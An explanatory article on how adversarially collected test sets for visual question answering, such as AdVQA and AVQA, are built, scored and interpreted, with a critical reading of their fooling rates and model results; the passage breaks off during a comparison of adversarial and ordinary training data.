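# Adversarially collected test sets for multimodal models: how they are built and what they measure

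## Visual questions, held-out tests and two meanings of "adversarial"

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one kind of material, most often text and images, sometimes sound or video too. Researchers measure such models on test sets, which are collections of examples with known answers. The builders of most test sets choose examples without checking how any model does on them. In adversarial collection, builders look for natural, unaltered examples that one chosen model, called the target model, gets wrong, and keep only those. Because the examples come from a model's failures, a low score on such a set does not necessarily mean a high rate of failure elsewhere. Interpreting the score requires some knowledge of the ordinary tests that adversarial sets grew out of.

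The first multimodal sets of this kind used visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked three models of the time two questions about a photograph of two cats and a television. All three correctly answered "2" to a typical question, "How many cats are in the image?" They all failed on "What brand is the tv?", which is also a fair question. The correct answer is "lg", but one model answered "sony" and the other two answered "samsung".

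The open-ended form of the task goes back to *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). Crowdworkers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in them. In pilot studies, the researchers asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would find hard. The robot version produced the most interesting questions, so the researchers told workers in the final instructions to "stump this smart robot" with a question any human could easily answer by looking at the picture. The standard data was therefore adversarial from the start, but only against an imaginary opponent, because the workers never saw a machine's reply.

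### Scoring a free-form answer

Open questions seldom have a single right wording. One person calls a wall "white" and another calls it "off-white". Agrawal and colleagues therefore gathered ten answers to every question, each from a different worker, and these ten form the answer key. A model's answer earns

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Three matches bring full credit, and further matches add nothing.

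*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives the example question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four of the ten people answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". By the formula, "diced" scores 1, "cubed" 2/3 and "with knife" 1/3. The official code refines this by applying the formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine people and averaging the results, because a person whose answer is used for the human comparison can only be matched against the other nine. For "cubed", eight of those groups contain both people who said it (2/3 each) and two contain only one of them (1/3 each), which averages to 0.6. The published scores are therefore 100 percent for four or more matches, 90 for three, 60 for two and 30 for one.

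The evaluation code converts answers to lower case, turns number words into digits and drops articles before comparing them, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The resulting strings must be identical to match. A survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), gives the standard example of the problem with exact matching, in which a model answers "dog" when the key has "dogs" and is marked wrong.

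The rule can also be too generous. If six people say "no" and four say "yes", both answers earn full marks. An earlier survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), objected that a program answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71 percent on them, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58 percent.

Papers use the same rule to calculate human performance, which Agrawal and colleagues measured at 83.30 percent overall, with 95.77 percent on yes/no questions but only 72.67 percent on those whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number. They attributed part of the shortfall from 100 percent to synonyms and plurals. "Human accuracy" on VQA therefore largely measures how often people choose the same words. A model that has learned the most popular wording could score higher than the average person without being any better at interpreting images.

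### What a held-out test set estimates

A held-out test set consists of examples that its builders set aside at random from the same source as the training data, without regard to any model's answers. Because every question in the source had the same chance of being chosen, the test contains easy and hard questions in roughly the same proportions as the source, and a model's average score on the test estimates its average score on the source.

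We can also estimate the size of the likely error. If a model gets 75 percent of 1,000 randomly drawn questions right, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000, or about 0.014. The usual 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, 2.7 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on the source probably lies between 72 and 78 percent. Partial credit of the VQA kind can only shrink this margin, but asking several questions about one photograph widens it, because those questions are not quite independent draws. With hundreds of thousands of questions, the margin falls to a fraction of a point, and sampling error is no longer a serious concern.

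The margin is valid only if nobody has tuned a model to the test questions. To guard against this, the VQA organisers kept results on a "test-reserve" portion private and treated a large gap between a method's score there and its score on the main test portion as suspicious. The estimate also applies only to questions from the same source, which for VQA means questions that sighted crowdworkers thought up while looking at COCO photographs. Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that these questions poorly represent what blind users need to ask about pictures they have taken themselves.

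Rare failures also have little effect on a model's score when the test set is a random sample. If one question in a hundred contains a negation and a model gets every such question wrong, its score drops by at most one percentage point. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, used negation as their example of something systems learn to ignore when they are trained and tested on similar data. People handle negation easily, and its rarity in the corpus doesn't matter to a user who needs it.

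A model can also do well on a held-out set by using shortcuts, if the same shortcuts work throughout the source. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions in the original VQA data that began "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further or looking at the picture scored 87 percent, because workers tended to ask about things they could see.

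Goyal and colleagues' remedy became VQA v2, for years the standard data set for the task. For each question, they showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that guessed from the wording alone would therefore get at least one photograph of each pair wrong. The accuracy of a model that saw only the questions fell from 48.2 to 41.4 percent when it was moved from the old test data to the new. The best model that used both questions and photographs, without retraining, fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent. The finished set holds 1,105,904 questions, according to the VQA project's website.

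Models then caught up again. By 2021 the winner of the previous year's VQA challenge, MoViE+MCAN, scored 73.56 percent on VQA v2, against 80.78 for people. Sheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the data set was nearly saturated, though anyone who questioned such a model could see that the task was far from solved. Language researchers had reached the same view of their own benchmarks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, wrote that models with better-than-human scores "fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios".

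By then, a great deal of evidence supported the first half of that claim, but less supported the second. Most of the studies that Kiela and colleagues cited used other specially built challenge sets, and few recorded how often ordinary users encountered failures. The models behind these figures are long obsolete, but it is still unclear how far a challenge set reflects daily use.

### Altered inputs and natural failures

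In much of machine learning, "adversarial example" means a doctored input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify an image by adding a change that a person could hardly perceive, which they found by computing what would most increase the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the usual definition: an input made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to an example from the data set. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, and opens with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly until someone alters it imperceptibly.

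In the other sense, an adversarial example is an ordinary, unaltered input that somebody has picked out because a model gets it wrong, like the question about the television's brand. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes ImageNet-A, a large collection of such examples for image classification. Its builders downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers, a widely used type of image-recognition network. They removed the photographs that did not fool the classifiers, along with any for which either classifier gave the correct label more than 15 percent confidence. That left 7,500 unedited photographs.

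Adversarial collection deals only with this second kind. The distinction matters in practice because a natural failure can happen to any user, whereas an altered image usually implies an attacker with a computer. Progress on one problem also does not guarantee progress on the other. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) report evidence from computer vision that robustness to synthetic changes may bring little or no robustness to naturally occurring ones.

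"Adversarial" in this sense describes how someone found an example, not a fixed property of it. A question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another. An adversarial question need not be odd or unfair, although someone trying hard to fool a model may well end up writing questions that are.

### From trivia questions to Dynabench

Image researchers borrowed the method from work on text. In 2017 Ettinger and colleagues ran a contest in which "builders" submitted language systems and "breakers" tried to find their limits. The breakers studied the systems' output on sample data, then made small edits to real sentences. One suggested pair was "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", meant to make a system mistake "mad" for a complaint. However, the breakers could not see how a system responded to their sentences as they wrote them.

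*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) let people see a model's guesses while they wrote questions for it. The writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, an academic trivia game. As they typed, the screen showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words behind them. One writer's question about Brahms mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who is named in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the model got the answer at once. When the writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the model switched to Chopin. The project produced 1,213 questions. In a trial with sixty of them, human players got 89.7 percent right, against 84.2 percent for ordinary championship questions, a difference that could be due to chance. One model's accuracy fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent on the first round of questions. Writers who could not beat the system could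 still submit their questions, so the set also includes some that the system answered correctly.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built test sets only from examples that models got wrong. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose this approach because benchmarks were becoming obsolete faster. Models had taken about 15 years to come near human performance on a standard set of handwritten digits and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, but GLUE, a collection of language tests, stopped being a useful test almost at once.

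1. A worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote a statement to fit the label.
2. The model gave its verdict immediately. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If it was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. Only errors that survived the check could enter the test set. The team then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started another round.

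One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The model did not infer that the crowd must have believed it knew the goose's name. Confirmed errors made up 18.3 percent of the examples in the first round and 8.6 percent in the third. The first target model scored zero on the first test set because the builders had kept only examples it answered incorrectly.

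*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how far such results can differ from a held-out score. Workers read a Wikipedia passage and wrote questions whose answers were phrases in it, against three models of increasing strength. The strongest, RoBERTa, scored 93.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers on ordinary questions of this type. Workers beat it 44.0 percent of the time, and the weakest model 59.4 percent of the time. These results are compatible because the ordinary questions were written without a model to beat, whereas the workers could watch the model and adjust. Unlike the Quizbowl questions, these also became harder for humans as the model improved, so some of the added difficulty was not specific to models. People checking the test questions scored 78.5 on those aimed at the weakest model and 73.7 on those aimed at the strongest.

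Bartolo and colleagues also distinguished live feedback from screening, a distinction that carried over to later multimodal sets. In their own work, the writer gets feedback from the model while writing, whereas in screening, builders run finished examples through a model and keep those that meet a failure rule, as with ImageNet-A. Bartolo and colleagues noted that an ordinary data set is the limiting case in which the model in the loop is always wrong, so every question is accepted.

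Facebook's AI laboratory put the live version, a platform called Dynabench, on a public website in September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gave the example of a glowing restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and adds that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon, which a model might well classify as negative. Dynabench began with four language tasks. Its main statistic was the fooling rate, the share of submitted examples that the target model got wrong and that other people confirmed as errors. By 2021 the rate was between 33 and 44 percent on all four tasks. Users had contributed more than 500,000 examples by the time MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs industry benchmarks, took over the platform's development.

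Kiela and colleagues justified the design by arguing that the average case, which held-out data measure, is much less interesting than the worst case for a system that will do critical work among people. Their argument is a better reason to measure both cases than to drop one. They conceded that purely adversarial collection risks producing unnatural data, and that one should ideally combine it with naturally occurring examples.

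Dynabench at first accepted only English text, and only tasks where software could easily check whether the model was wrong. Free-form answers are harder to check because no answer key exists when someone writes a new question. Kiela and colleagues suggested asking the question's writer whether the model was wrong. This suits visual questions, since the writer is looking at the picture. Sheng and colleagues used the platform this way to build AdVQA, to their knowledge the first human-adversarial set for any multimodal task. Another visual set, AVQA, appeared the same year.

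## How AdVQA was collected: writing, checking and answering questions that fool a model

Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA in three stages, using workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers first wrote questions to fool a live model, and other workers checked that the model had really failed. Ten people then answered each question that passed this check, so that software could grade later models against their answers.

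### Writing against a live model

Workers had to be in the United States, use a computer rather than a phone, and have at least 100 previously approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent. New workers read eleven sample questions, some valid and some not, then took a seven-question quiz where they judged whether an answer was correct or whether a question was valid. Anyone who failed got an explanation and a second try on similar questions.

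An admitted worker saw one COCO photograph, which they could magnify to see small details, and typed a question about it. The target model, MoViE+MCAN, answered immediately. If the worker thought the answer was wrong, they reported a success and the task ended. Otherwise they tried another question about the same photograph, and could stop after about ten. Workers could also skip a photograph after three failed attempts, since some offer little to ask about. The researchers paid a bonus for each reported success that two other people later confirmed.

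Sheng and colleagues published ten randomly chosen questions with all their human answers. One of them is "How many people can be seen in the room?" The sample doesn't include MoViE+MCAN's answer, but the question could pass the first stage only if its writer believed that answer was wrong.

This stage removes every question that the writer judged the model to have answered correctly, and it is the only stage that makes the set adversarial. The other two stages are quality control that any crowdsourced test set might use.

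### Checking the claim

Two new workers looked at the image, the question and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply was correct and whether the question was valid. A third worker settled disagreements. A question is valid if the image is both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs the image to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the image shows no people, or several people doing different things.

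Without the validity rule, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to ask a question so vague that almost any answer could count as wrong. The question about the room is valid because the answer depends on the photograph and a careful viewer can count the people. Its checkers must also have agreed with the writer that the model's count was wrong.

Checkers saw only the failures that writers reported. If a writer mistakenly accepted a wrong answer from the model, nobody checked it, so checking could lower the number of recorded failures but not raise it.

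### Building the answer key

The researchers collected answers to each remaining question from ten people, using instructions similar to those for the original VQA data. They occasionally included questions with one known answer and barred anyone who failed this check three times.

Five of the ten people who answered counted six people in the room, three counted seven, one counted five and one counted eight. Under the official VQA scoring, a later model that answers "6" gets full credit, "7" gets 90 percent, and "5" or "8" gets 30 percent. A checker who counted six would have marked "7" wrong, even though that answer gets 90 percent under this scoring. Such disagreements probably help explain why the target model scores 13.89 percent rather than zero on the final test set. When Sheng and colleagues ran the model again on questions where all the human answers agreed, it got fewer than 0.2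 percent right.

The ten people could also mark a question "unanswerable", which the researchers intended as a last filter for bad questions. The researchers did not report how many such votes would exclude a question, and some doubtful questions clearly remained. "Unanswerable" was the most common answer in the key for questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, and a program that always gave it would score 8.83 percent on those questions.

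### How many questions survived

The two versions of the AdVQA paper give different question counts. Sheng and colleagues described 28,522 questions in a June 2021 preprint. They then collected more, and the final version, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year, describes the 46,807 questions in the public release.

| | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted | 75,669 | 208,932 |
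| Claimed to fool the model | 33,074 (43.71%) | 85,537 (40.94%) |
| Validated as fooling it | 28,522 (37.69%) | 75,571 (36.17%) |
| Kept in the data set | 28,522 | 46,807 |
| Tries per success, mean / median | 5.25 / 4 | 5.33 / 4 |
| Seconds per success, mean / median | 226 / 167 | 203 / 107 |

The preprint's data set contained every validated question. For the final version, the researchers randomly selected two questions for each of 5,000 validation photographs and one for each of 36,807 test photographs, to balance the contributions of different workers. This sample left out 28,764 questions that people had confirmed the model answered incorrectly, so the size of the final set is a poor measure of how many failures the workers found.

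Most of the discarded questions were dropped at the first stage. For 59 percent of the 208,932 questions, the writer did not claim to have fooled the model. Checkers then rejected 9,966 claims, about 12 percent of those they saw.

### What the fooling rates measure

The claimed fooling rate is the number of reported successes divided by the number of questions submitted. The validated rate, Dynabench's main statistic, counts only confirmed successes. Sheng and colleagues rightly prefer the validated rate as a measure of the model, since the claimed rate also includes the writers' mistakes.

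Even the validated rate measures how often the model fails on questions that people were paid to write to fool it, not on ordinary questions. The rate for MoViE+MCAN is 36 percent, lower than one might expect from a data set consisting entirely of failures. The model was already losing about 26 points on VQA v2, though some of those points were lost over wording that a human checker would probably have accepted. Still, people trying to fool the model accepted its answer about six times in ten.

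A third measure is the number of tries, which Sheng and colleagues define as the attempts a worker needed to find a validated failure. They report a mean of 5.33, which is hard to reconcile with their totals. Dividing 208,932 submissions by 75,571 validated failures gives 2.76 submissions per failure, about half the reported mean. The preprint has the same problem, with a reported mean of 5.25 and a ratio of 2.65.

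The equivalent figures for Adversarial NLI are much more consistent. In its first round, Nie and colleagues found that the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68 percent of submissions, which implies about 3.4 submissions per disagreement and matches the mean number of tries they reported. Sheng and colleagues do not explain the mismatch in their data. They may have averaged over photographs or workers in a way that gave more weight to cases that took many tries, or left some attempts out of the total. The ratio of 2.76 is safer to use because anyone can recalculate it from the published counts.

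Time per success can be measured without deciding what counts as an attempt. The preprint's mean of 226 seconds is the source of the often-repeated "around 4 minutes", and the final mean was 203 seconds. The median, which fell from 167 seconds in the preprint to 107, is a better guide to a typical case because a minority of slow successes pulled the mean up. Since the validated rate barely changed, the drop was probably due to workers becoming quicker at the task rather than the model becoming easier to fool.

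Sheng and colleagues compared AdVQA's validated rate with the 9.52 percent reported for Adversarial NLI and concluded that "fooling models is a lot easier for VQA than for NLI". The 9.52 percent pools all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, including the two against retrained models. MoViE+MCAN had no adversarial training, so the fairer comparison is with the first round's 18.3 percent, and AdVQA's rate is still about twice that.

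Part of the remaining gap may come from the form of the tasks. A language inference model chooses among three labels and can guess correctly a third of the time, whereas a visual question may have hundreds of plausible answers. Kiela and colleagues warned that fooling rates from different tasks are not necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and target models differ. Their table lists a rate of 33.24 percent for language inference on Dynabench, which is close to AdVQA's rate. Since language inference alone has produced rates of both 9.52 and 33.24 percent, a difference in fooling rates between two tasks is weak evidence about which one models handle better. Nie and colleagues made the narrower claim that a lower rate indicates a better model if the annotators' quality and the difficulty of the source material stay constant.

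### Counting, reading and other reliable tricks

The questions kept in AdVQA differ sharply from ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of each answer type in the main test portions.

| Answer type | VQA v2 | AdVQA, preprint | AdVQA, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38.36 | 17.89 | 23.22 |
| Number | 12.31 | 41.91 | 35.73 |
| Other | 49.33 | 40.20 | 41.05 |

Number questions are nearly three times as common in the final AdVQA as in VQA v2. Almost 28 percent of AdVQA's validation questions begin with "how many". The most frequent questions include "how many people are there", "how many ears are visible", "how many fingers are visible" and "what time is it". AdVQA questions are also longer, averaging 8.1 words against 6.3 in VQA v2, partly because workers often had to single out one person or object in the scene.

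This mix of question types partly reflects the model's weaknesses, since earlier work had already found that VQA models count badly, but it also reflects what workers chose to ask. A counting question is quick to type and has a definite answer, so checkers are less likely to dispute the failure and the writer is more likely to get the bonus. Sheng and colleagues reported question types only for the surviving questions, not for all 208,932 submissions, so readers can't tell whether counting questions fooled the model unusually often or workers just asked a lot of them.

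Between versions, the share of number questions fell from 41.91 to 35.73 percent after the researchers collected more data and balanced workers' contributions. The target model stayed the same, which suggests that workers' habits affected the mix of questions. A few prolific workers who favoured counting could have produced the earlier figure.

Many questions also require reading. One asks what three letters spell, and all ten people answered "pub". Another asks what is written on the side of a boat, and all ten answered "sanssouci". To estimate how common such questions are, Sheng and colleagues ran Rosetta, a text-recognition system, on the validation photographs. The text it detected contained the answer to 11.1 percent of the questions, allowing for one wrong character. They also examined fifty questions by hand and judged that sixteen, or 32 percent, required reading or understanding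 text.

The automatic figure is probably too low, because Rosetta misses some text and an answer can depend on a sign without repeating its words. The percentages from the sample of fifty are not reliable estimates for the whole set either. The researchers judged that only one of the fifty questions required counting, but a random fifty validation questions should include about fourteen that begin with "how many", and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The sample does show that questions often combine several demands. Seventeen needed an understanding of position, ten of colour, and five some outside knowledge.

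Another obstacle was that VQA models of that period usually picked their answers from a fixed list of common ones, which included neither "pub" nor "sanssouci". Sheng and colleagues calculated that the standard list for VQA v2 covered the answers to 87.2 percent of AdVQA's validation questions. A model restricted to that list would fail on the rest however well it understood the photograph, but this explains only a small part of the results below.

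### How other models scored

Sheng and colleagues also tested models that had not been used to collect the questions. They trained each model on ordinary VQA data, chose the saved version that scored best on AdVQA's validation questions, and averaged the scores from three training runs. The table gives the final scores, in percent, for some of these models.

| Model | Information used | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
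|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Photograph only | 26.66 | 20.59 |
| BERT | Question only | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| ViLT | Both | 62.30 | 31.00 |
| UniT | Both | 64.34 | 32.12 |
| VisualBERT | Both | 70.40 | 31.96 |
| UNITER-Large | Both | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VILLA-Large | Both | 72.02 | 28.59 |
| M4C | Both, plus detected text | 67.66 | 36.57 |

A model's rank on VQA v2 barely predicts its rank on AdVQA. UNITER-Large had the highest VQA v2 score of these models, but on AdVQA it scored slightly below BERT, which was never given the photographs. VILLA uses UNITER's design and adds training against small artificial alterations, but this training did not help it answer natural questions chosen to fool a model.

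People scored 89.01 percent on the same test. Most of the models scored about the same as a simple baseline, which got 31.86 percent by answering "no" to every yes/no question, "2" to every number question and "unanswerable" to everything else.

Falling below this baseline is less serious than it sounds, because the baseline uses the most common answers in AdVQA's own validation set and so has information about the adversarial data that the models did not get in training. The baseline also does well on yes/no questions because of how the set was made. Models trained on VQA data, where "yes" is the more common answer, will probably say "yes" too often, and each mistake of this kind adds a question whose answer is "no". Always saying "no" scores 65.87 percent on AdVQA's yes/no questions, against 56.77 percent for VisualBERT.

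BERT did well for similar reasons. It answered "no" to 66.6 percent of yes/no questions, compared with 54.1 percent for VisualBERT. On other questions, BERT gave stereotyped answers. It mostly answered "stop" when asked about a sign, "tennis racket" when asked what somebody was holding, and "new york" when asked for a city.

If the models were failing partly because AdVQA has a different mix of questions and answers, further training on that mix should help. Sheng and colleagues trained two models further on the AdVQA validation questions. VisualBERT's accuracy rose from 31.96 to 39.49 percent, and that of ViLBERT, a similar model, rose from 32.01 to 38.11 percent. Both models still scored about fifty points below people.

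The preprint reported lower scores than the final version. Most models scored between 64 and 74 percent on VQA v2 but between 25 and 29 percent on AdVQA. M4C scored highest on AdVQA, at 33.52 percent, and the baseline scored 27.39 percent. Since a better model cannot explain the baseline's rise of more than four points in the final version, the main cause is probably the changed mix of questions, with more yes/no questions and fewer counting questions. The same change would have raised many of the models' scores too.

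M4C led in both the preprint and the final version. Sheng and colleagues attributed this to its ability to read text in the photograph, and the preprint's breakdown supports them: M4C beat VisualBERT by about five points on both number questions and "other" questions, where reading should help most. In the final breakdown, M4C's lead on both is a point or less, and its largest lead is eight points, on yes/no questions. Reading may still matter, but the final figures do not show that it explains most of M4C's lead. A large version of VinVL did beat M4C in the preprint's appendix, scoring 37.12 percent on the validation questions against M4C's 33.33, though VinVL's training data had included some of the same photographs.

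All of these systems are now obsolete. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model from 2024, on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions. The model scored 30.46 percent before any further training and 49.82 percent after training on VQA v2. The best training method tested raised the AdVQA score to 50.99 percent. This result shows progress without any training on adversarial questions, though a model this small doesn't show what the leading systems of 2026 would score. After ordinary training, PaliGemma scored 86.29 percent on VQA v2, 36 points higher than on AdVQA. That gap has hardly changed since 2021, when it was 38 points for VisualBERT.

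VizWiz, not AdVQA, was the hardest set in that comparison. It contains questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken in daily life, and nobody selected the questions to fool a model. After the same ordinary training, PaliGemma scored 22.92 percent on VizWiz, 42.08 percent on questions about text in images, and 48.30 percent on questions that need outside knowledge.

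## Repeating the collection in rounds against retrained models

AdVQA's workers wrote all their questions against a single, unchanging model. In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) retrained their models on the failures that people had found, then sent people back to look for more. Three rounds of this produced AVQA. The procedure comes from Adversarial NLI, where Nie and colleagues used it for text. In principle, a test built this way never becomes obsolete, because once models do well on one round, the builders can start another against a stronger model.

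### How a round worked

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw an image and wrote a question about it. Software picked one of three target models at random for each question and showed the worker that model's answer immediately.
2. The worker judged the answer "definitely correct", "not sure" or "definitely wrong". Only "definitely wrong" counted as a success, and the worker then typed the right answer. Otherwise the worker tried another question, up to five in all.
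3. Nine other people saw the image and the question, wrote their own answers and rated their confidence. Together with the writer's answer, these made up the usual ten-answer key.
4. Li and colleagues retrained the three models with the new questions added to their training data, and began the next round with new images.

The three models were LXMERT, UNITER-B and UNITER-L, the last two being a smaller and a larger version of the same design. All three were first trained on VQA v2 and on questions from Visual Genome, another large collection of annotated photographs. Li and colleagues picked among them at random so that the questions would not exploit the quirks of a single model. A question had to fool only the model that answered it, and the other two might have got it right. This is one reason the target models score around 20 percent on the finished test rather than zero.

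Checking also differed from AdVQA, where two people judged the model's reply. Li and colleagues compared the reply with the nine new answers and rejected a claimed failure if more than three matched it. They also discarded a question if no two of the nine answers matched each other. This second rule is lenient, so some questions with disputed answers must have passed.

The validation and test sets contain only confirmed failures. The training set also includes questions that the models answered correctly.

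Li and colleagues avoided COCO photographs because the models had already trained on them. The first round used images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and the second used different images from the same collection. The third round added pictures posted online by users, from the Fakeddit data set, and film stills from the VCR data set.

### Fooling rates that did not fall

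If retraining had made the models harder to fool, fooling rates should have dropped from round to round, and workers should have needed more tries. The table gives the figures from the August 2021 revision of the preprint.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 13,700 | 13,100 | 11,100 |
| Questions submitted | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 |
| Claimed fooling rate | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
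| Validated fooling rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Tries per success, mean | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per success | 71.0 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

Workers fooled the retrained models about as easily as the original ones, and faster. In every round, they collected more than 80 percent of the examples within two tries.

Even within this one version, the first round has two counts of verified questions, 38,700 in the text and 45,600 in the table of statistics. The larger number covers every question that received ten answers, including some for which the check did not confirm the claimed failure.

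The second round's validated rate also fits poorly with the other figures. Checking removed 28 percent of the claimed failures in the first round and 32 percent in the third, but a rate of 49.0 percent would mean it removed only 13 percent in the second. Li and colleagues also put 30 percent of the confirmed failures into the test set, so the second round's 8,300 test questions imply about 27,700 confirmed failures, or 39 percent of submissions. If the true rate was nearer 39 percent, the models still did not improve between the first and second rounds, but they did only slightly worse.

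Most of the difference between the mean of 1.6 tries and AdVQA's 5.33 probably comes from how the two teams counted. AVQA's overall validated rate of 38.1 percent is equivalent to 2.6 submissions per confirmed failure, compared with 2.76 for AdVQA.

Li and colleagues suggested two explanations for the lack of progress. Workers may have learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models learned to overcome them, or the models may have learned little from the new questions. To see how the workers' approach changed, the researchers classified 300 random questions from each round by hand. The share of counting questions rose from 23.3 percent in the first round to 30.0 percent in the second and 35.3 percent in the third. The share of questions about relationships between objects rose from 8.3 to 28.3 percent. Later counting questions also more often concerned small or partly hidden objects.

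However, the images changed along with the workers. The share of questions that required reading rose from 10.7 percent in the first round to 22.7 percent in the second, then fell to 13.0 percent in the third. Li and colleagues attributed the rise to more images containing text. The first two rounds therefore differed in difficulty even though their images came from the same collection.

Li and colleagues deliberately changed the images in the third round, which makes the drop in the fooling rate from 49.0 to 34.4 percent almost impossible to interpret. Film stills mostly show people, as many COCO photographs do, so they suited models trained on COCO. In the supplementary results, a version of UNITER-B with no AVQA training scored 23.34 percent on third-round questions about film stills and 19.59 percent on those about Fakeddit pictures. Workers also chose "not sure" more often in this round,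 which lowers the fooling rate even if the model hasn't improved.

Running a fixed model alongside the retrained one can separate these causes. If people fool the fixed model more often over time, the people or the material must have changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, did this for text-only language inference. They ran twenty rounds on the same ten passages, with separate groups of workers facing a fixed model, a model retrained after every round, or no model. The fooling rate stayed roughly level for the fixed model and fell for the retrained one, so in that setting retraining made a model harder to fool.

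The small number of passages probably helped the retrained model. By the end, it had been trained on about 700 examples per passage, and workers had to find something new to ask about the same text. AVQA used new images in every round, so its models could not benefit from this kind of familiarity.

### What the models gained from the new questions

After the third round, Li and colleagues trained each model on the original data plus all the AVQA training questions. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

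| Model | AVQA test, before | AVQA test, after | VQA v2, before | VQA v2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 19.31 | 24.13 | 72.31 | 72.42 |
| UNITER-B | 18.81 | 24.10 | 72.70 | 72.66 |
| UNITER-L | 20.55 | 24.78 | 73.82 | 74.15 |

Training on 142,100 new questions raised UNITER-L's score on the adversarial test by about four points and barely changed its VQA v2 score. A gap of 49 points remained between the two tests.

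Even this modest gain may result partly from how the test questions were chosen. The original models were the targets in the first round, so the test questions from that round are ones that one of them had just failed. This lowers the original models' scores relative to those of the final models, which were never targets.

The third round shows the same effect in reverse. It targeted three models trained on the first two rounds, and each scored lower on the round's test questions than the same model without any AVQA training. UNITER-L scored 17.05 percent with that training and 19.77 percent without it. The trained version probably scored lower because the test contained questions it had already got wrong, not because training had made it worse at answering questions. An older model that had not been a target in any round gained 3.1 points on the whole AVQA test from the full training. That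 gain may be a fairer estimate of how much the training helps, though a weaker model may also learn less from it.

Some of what the model learned had little to do with images. Li and colleagues trained a version of UNITER-B on all the data with the image information blanked out. It scored 22.81 percent on the third-round test, against 23.27 percent for the version trained with images. The full model could have got most of its correct answers on that test from the question and how common each answer was. Images mattered more in the first round, where the model scored 19.75 percent without them and 24.93 percent with them.

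Adding questions that the models had already answered correctly also didn't help much. It nearly doubled the training data but changed UNITER-B's validation scores by only 0 to 1.2 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on the new questions improved results on other sets that probe weaknesses in VQA models. UNITER-B's accuracy rose from 64.56 to 65.42 percent on reworded questions, and by 0.6 and 1.4 points on two sets that test logical combinations such as negation. On a set that pairs each reasoning question with a simpler question about what is visible, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 56.80 to 57.93 percent. Two other sets use edited images, one with edits that should change a count and one with edits that should leave the answer unchanged. The model's rate of inconsistent answers fell from 39.97 to 38.40 percent on one of these sets and did not change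 on the other.

These changes are small, but nearly all are improvements. They do not show that adversarial questions are especially useful, because the comparison model was trained only on VQA v2. The same number of ordinary questions about the same new images might have helped just as much.

### Adversarial and ordinary training data compared

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had already made that comparison for text in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either while trying to fool one of two models or with no model present. All groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus for fooling a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group, so any difference in the results came from how people had written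 the questions.

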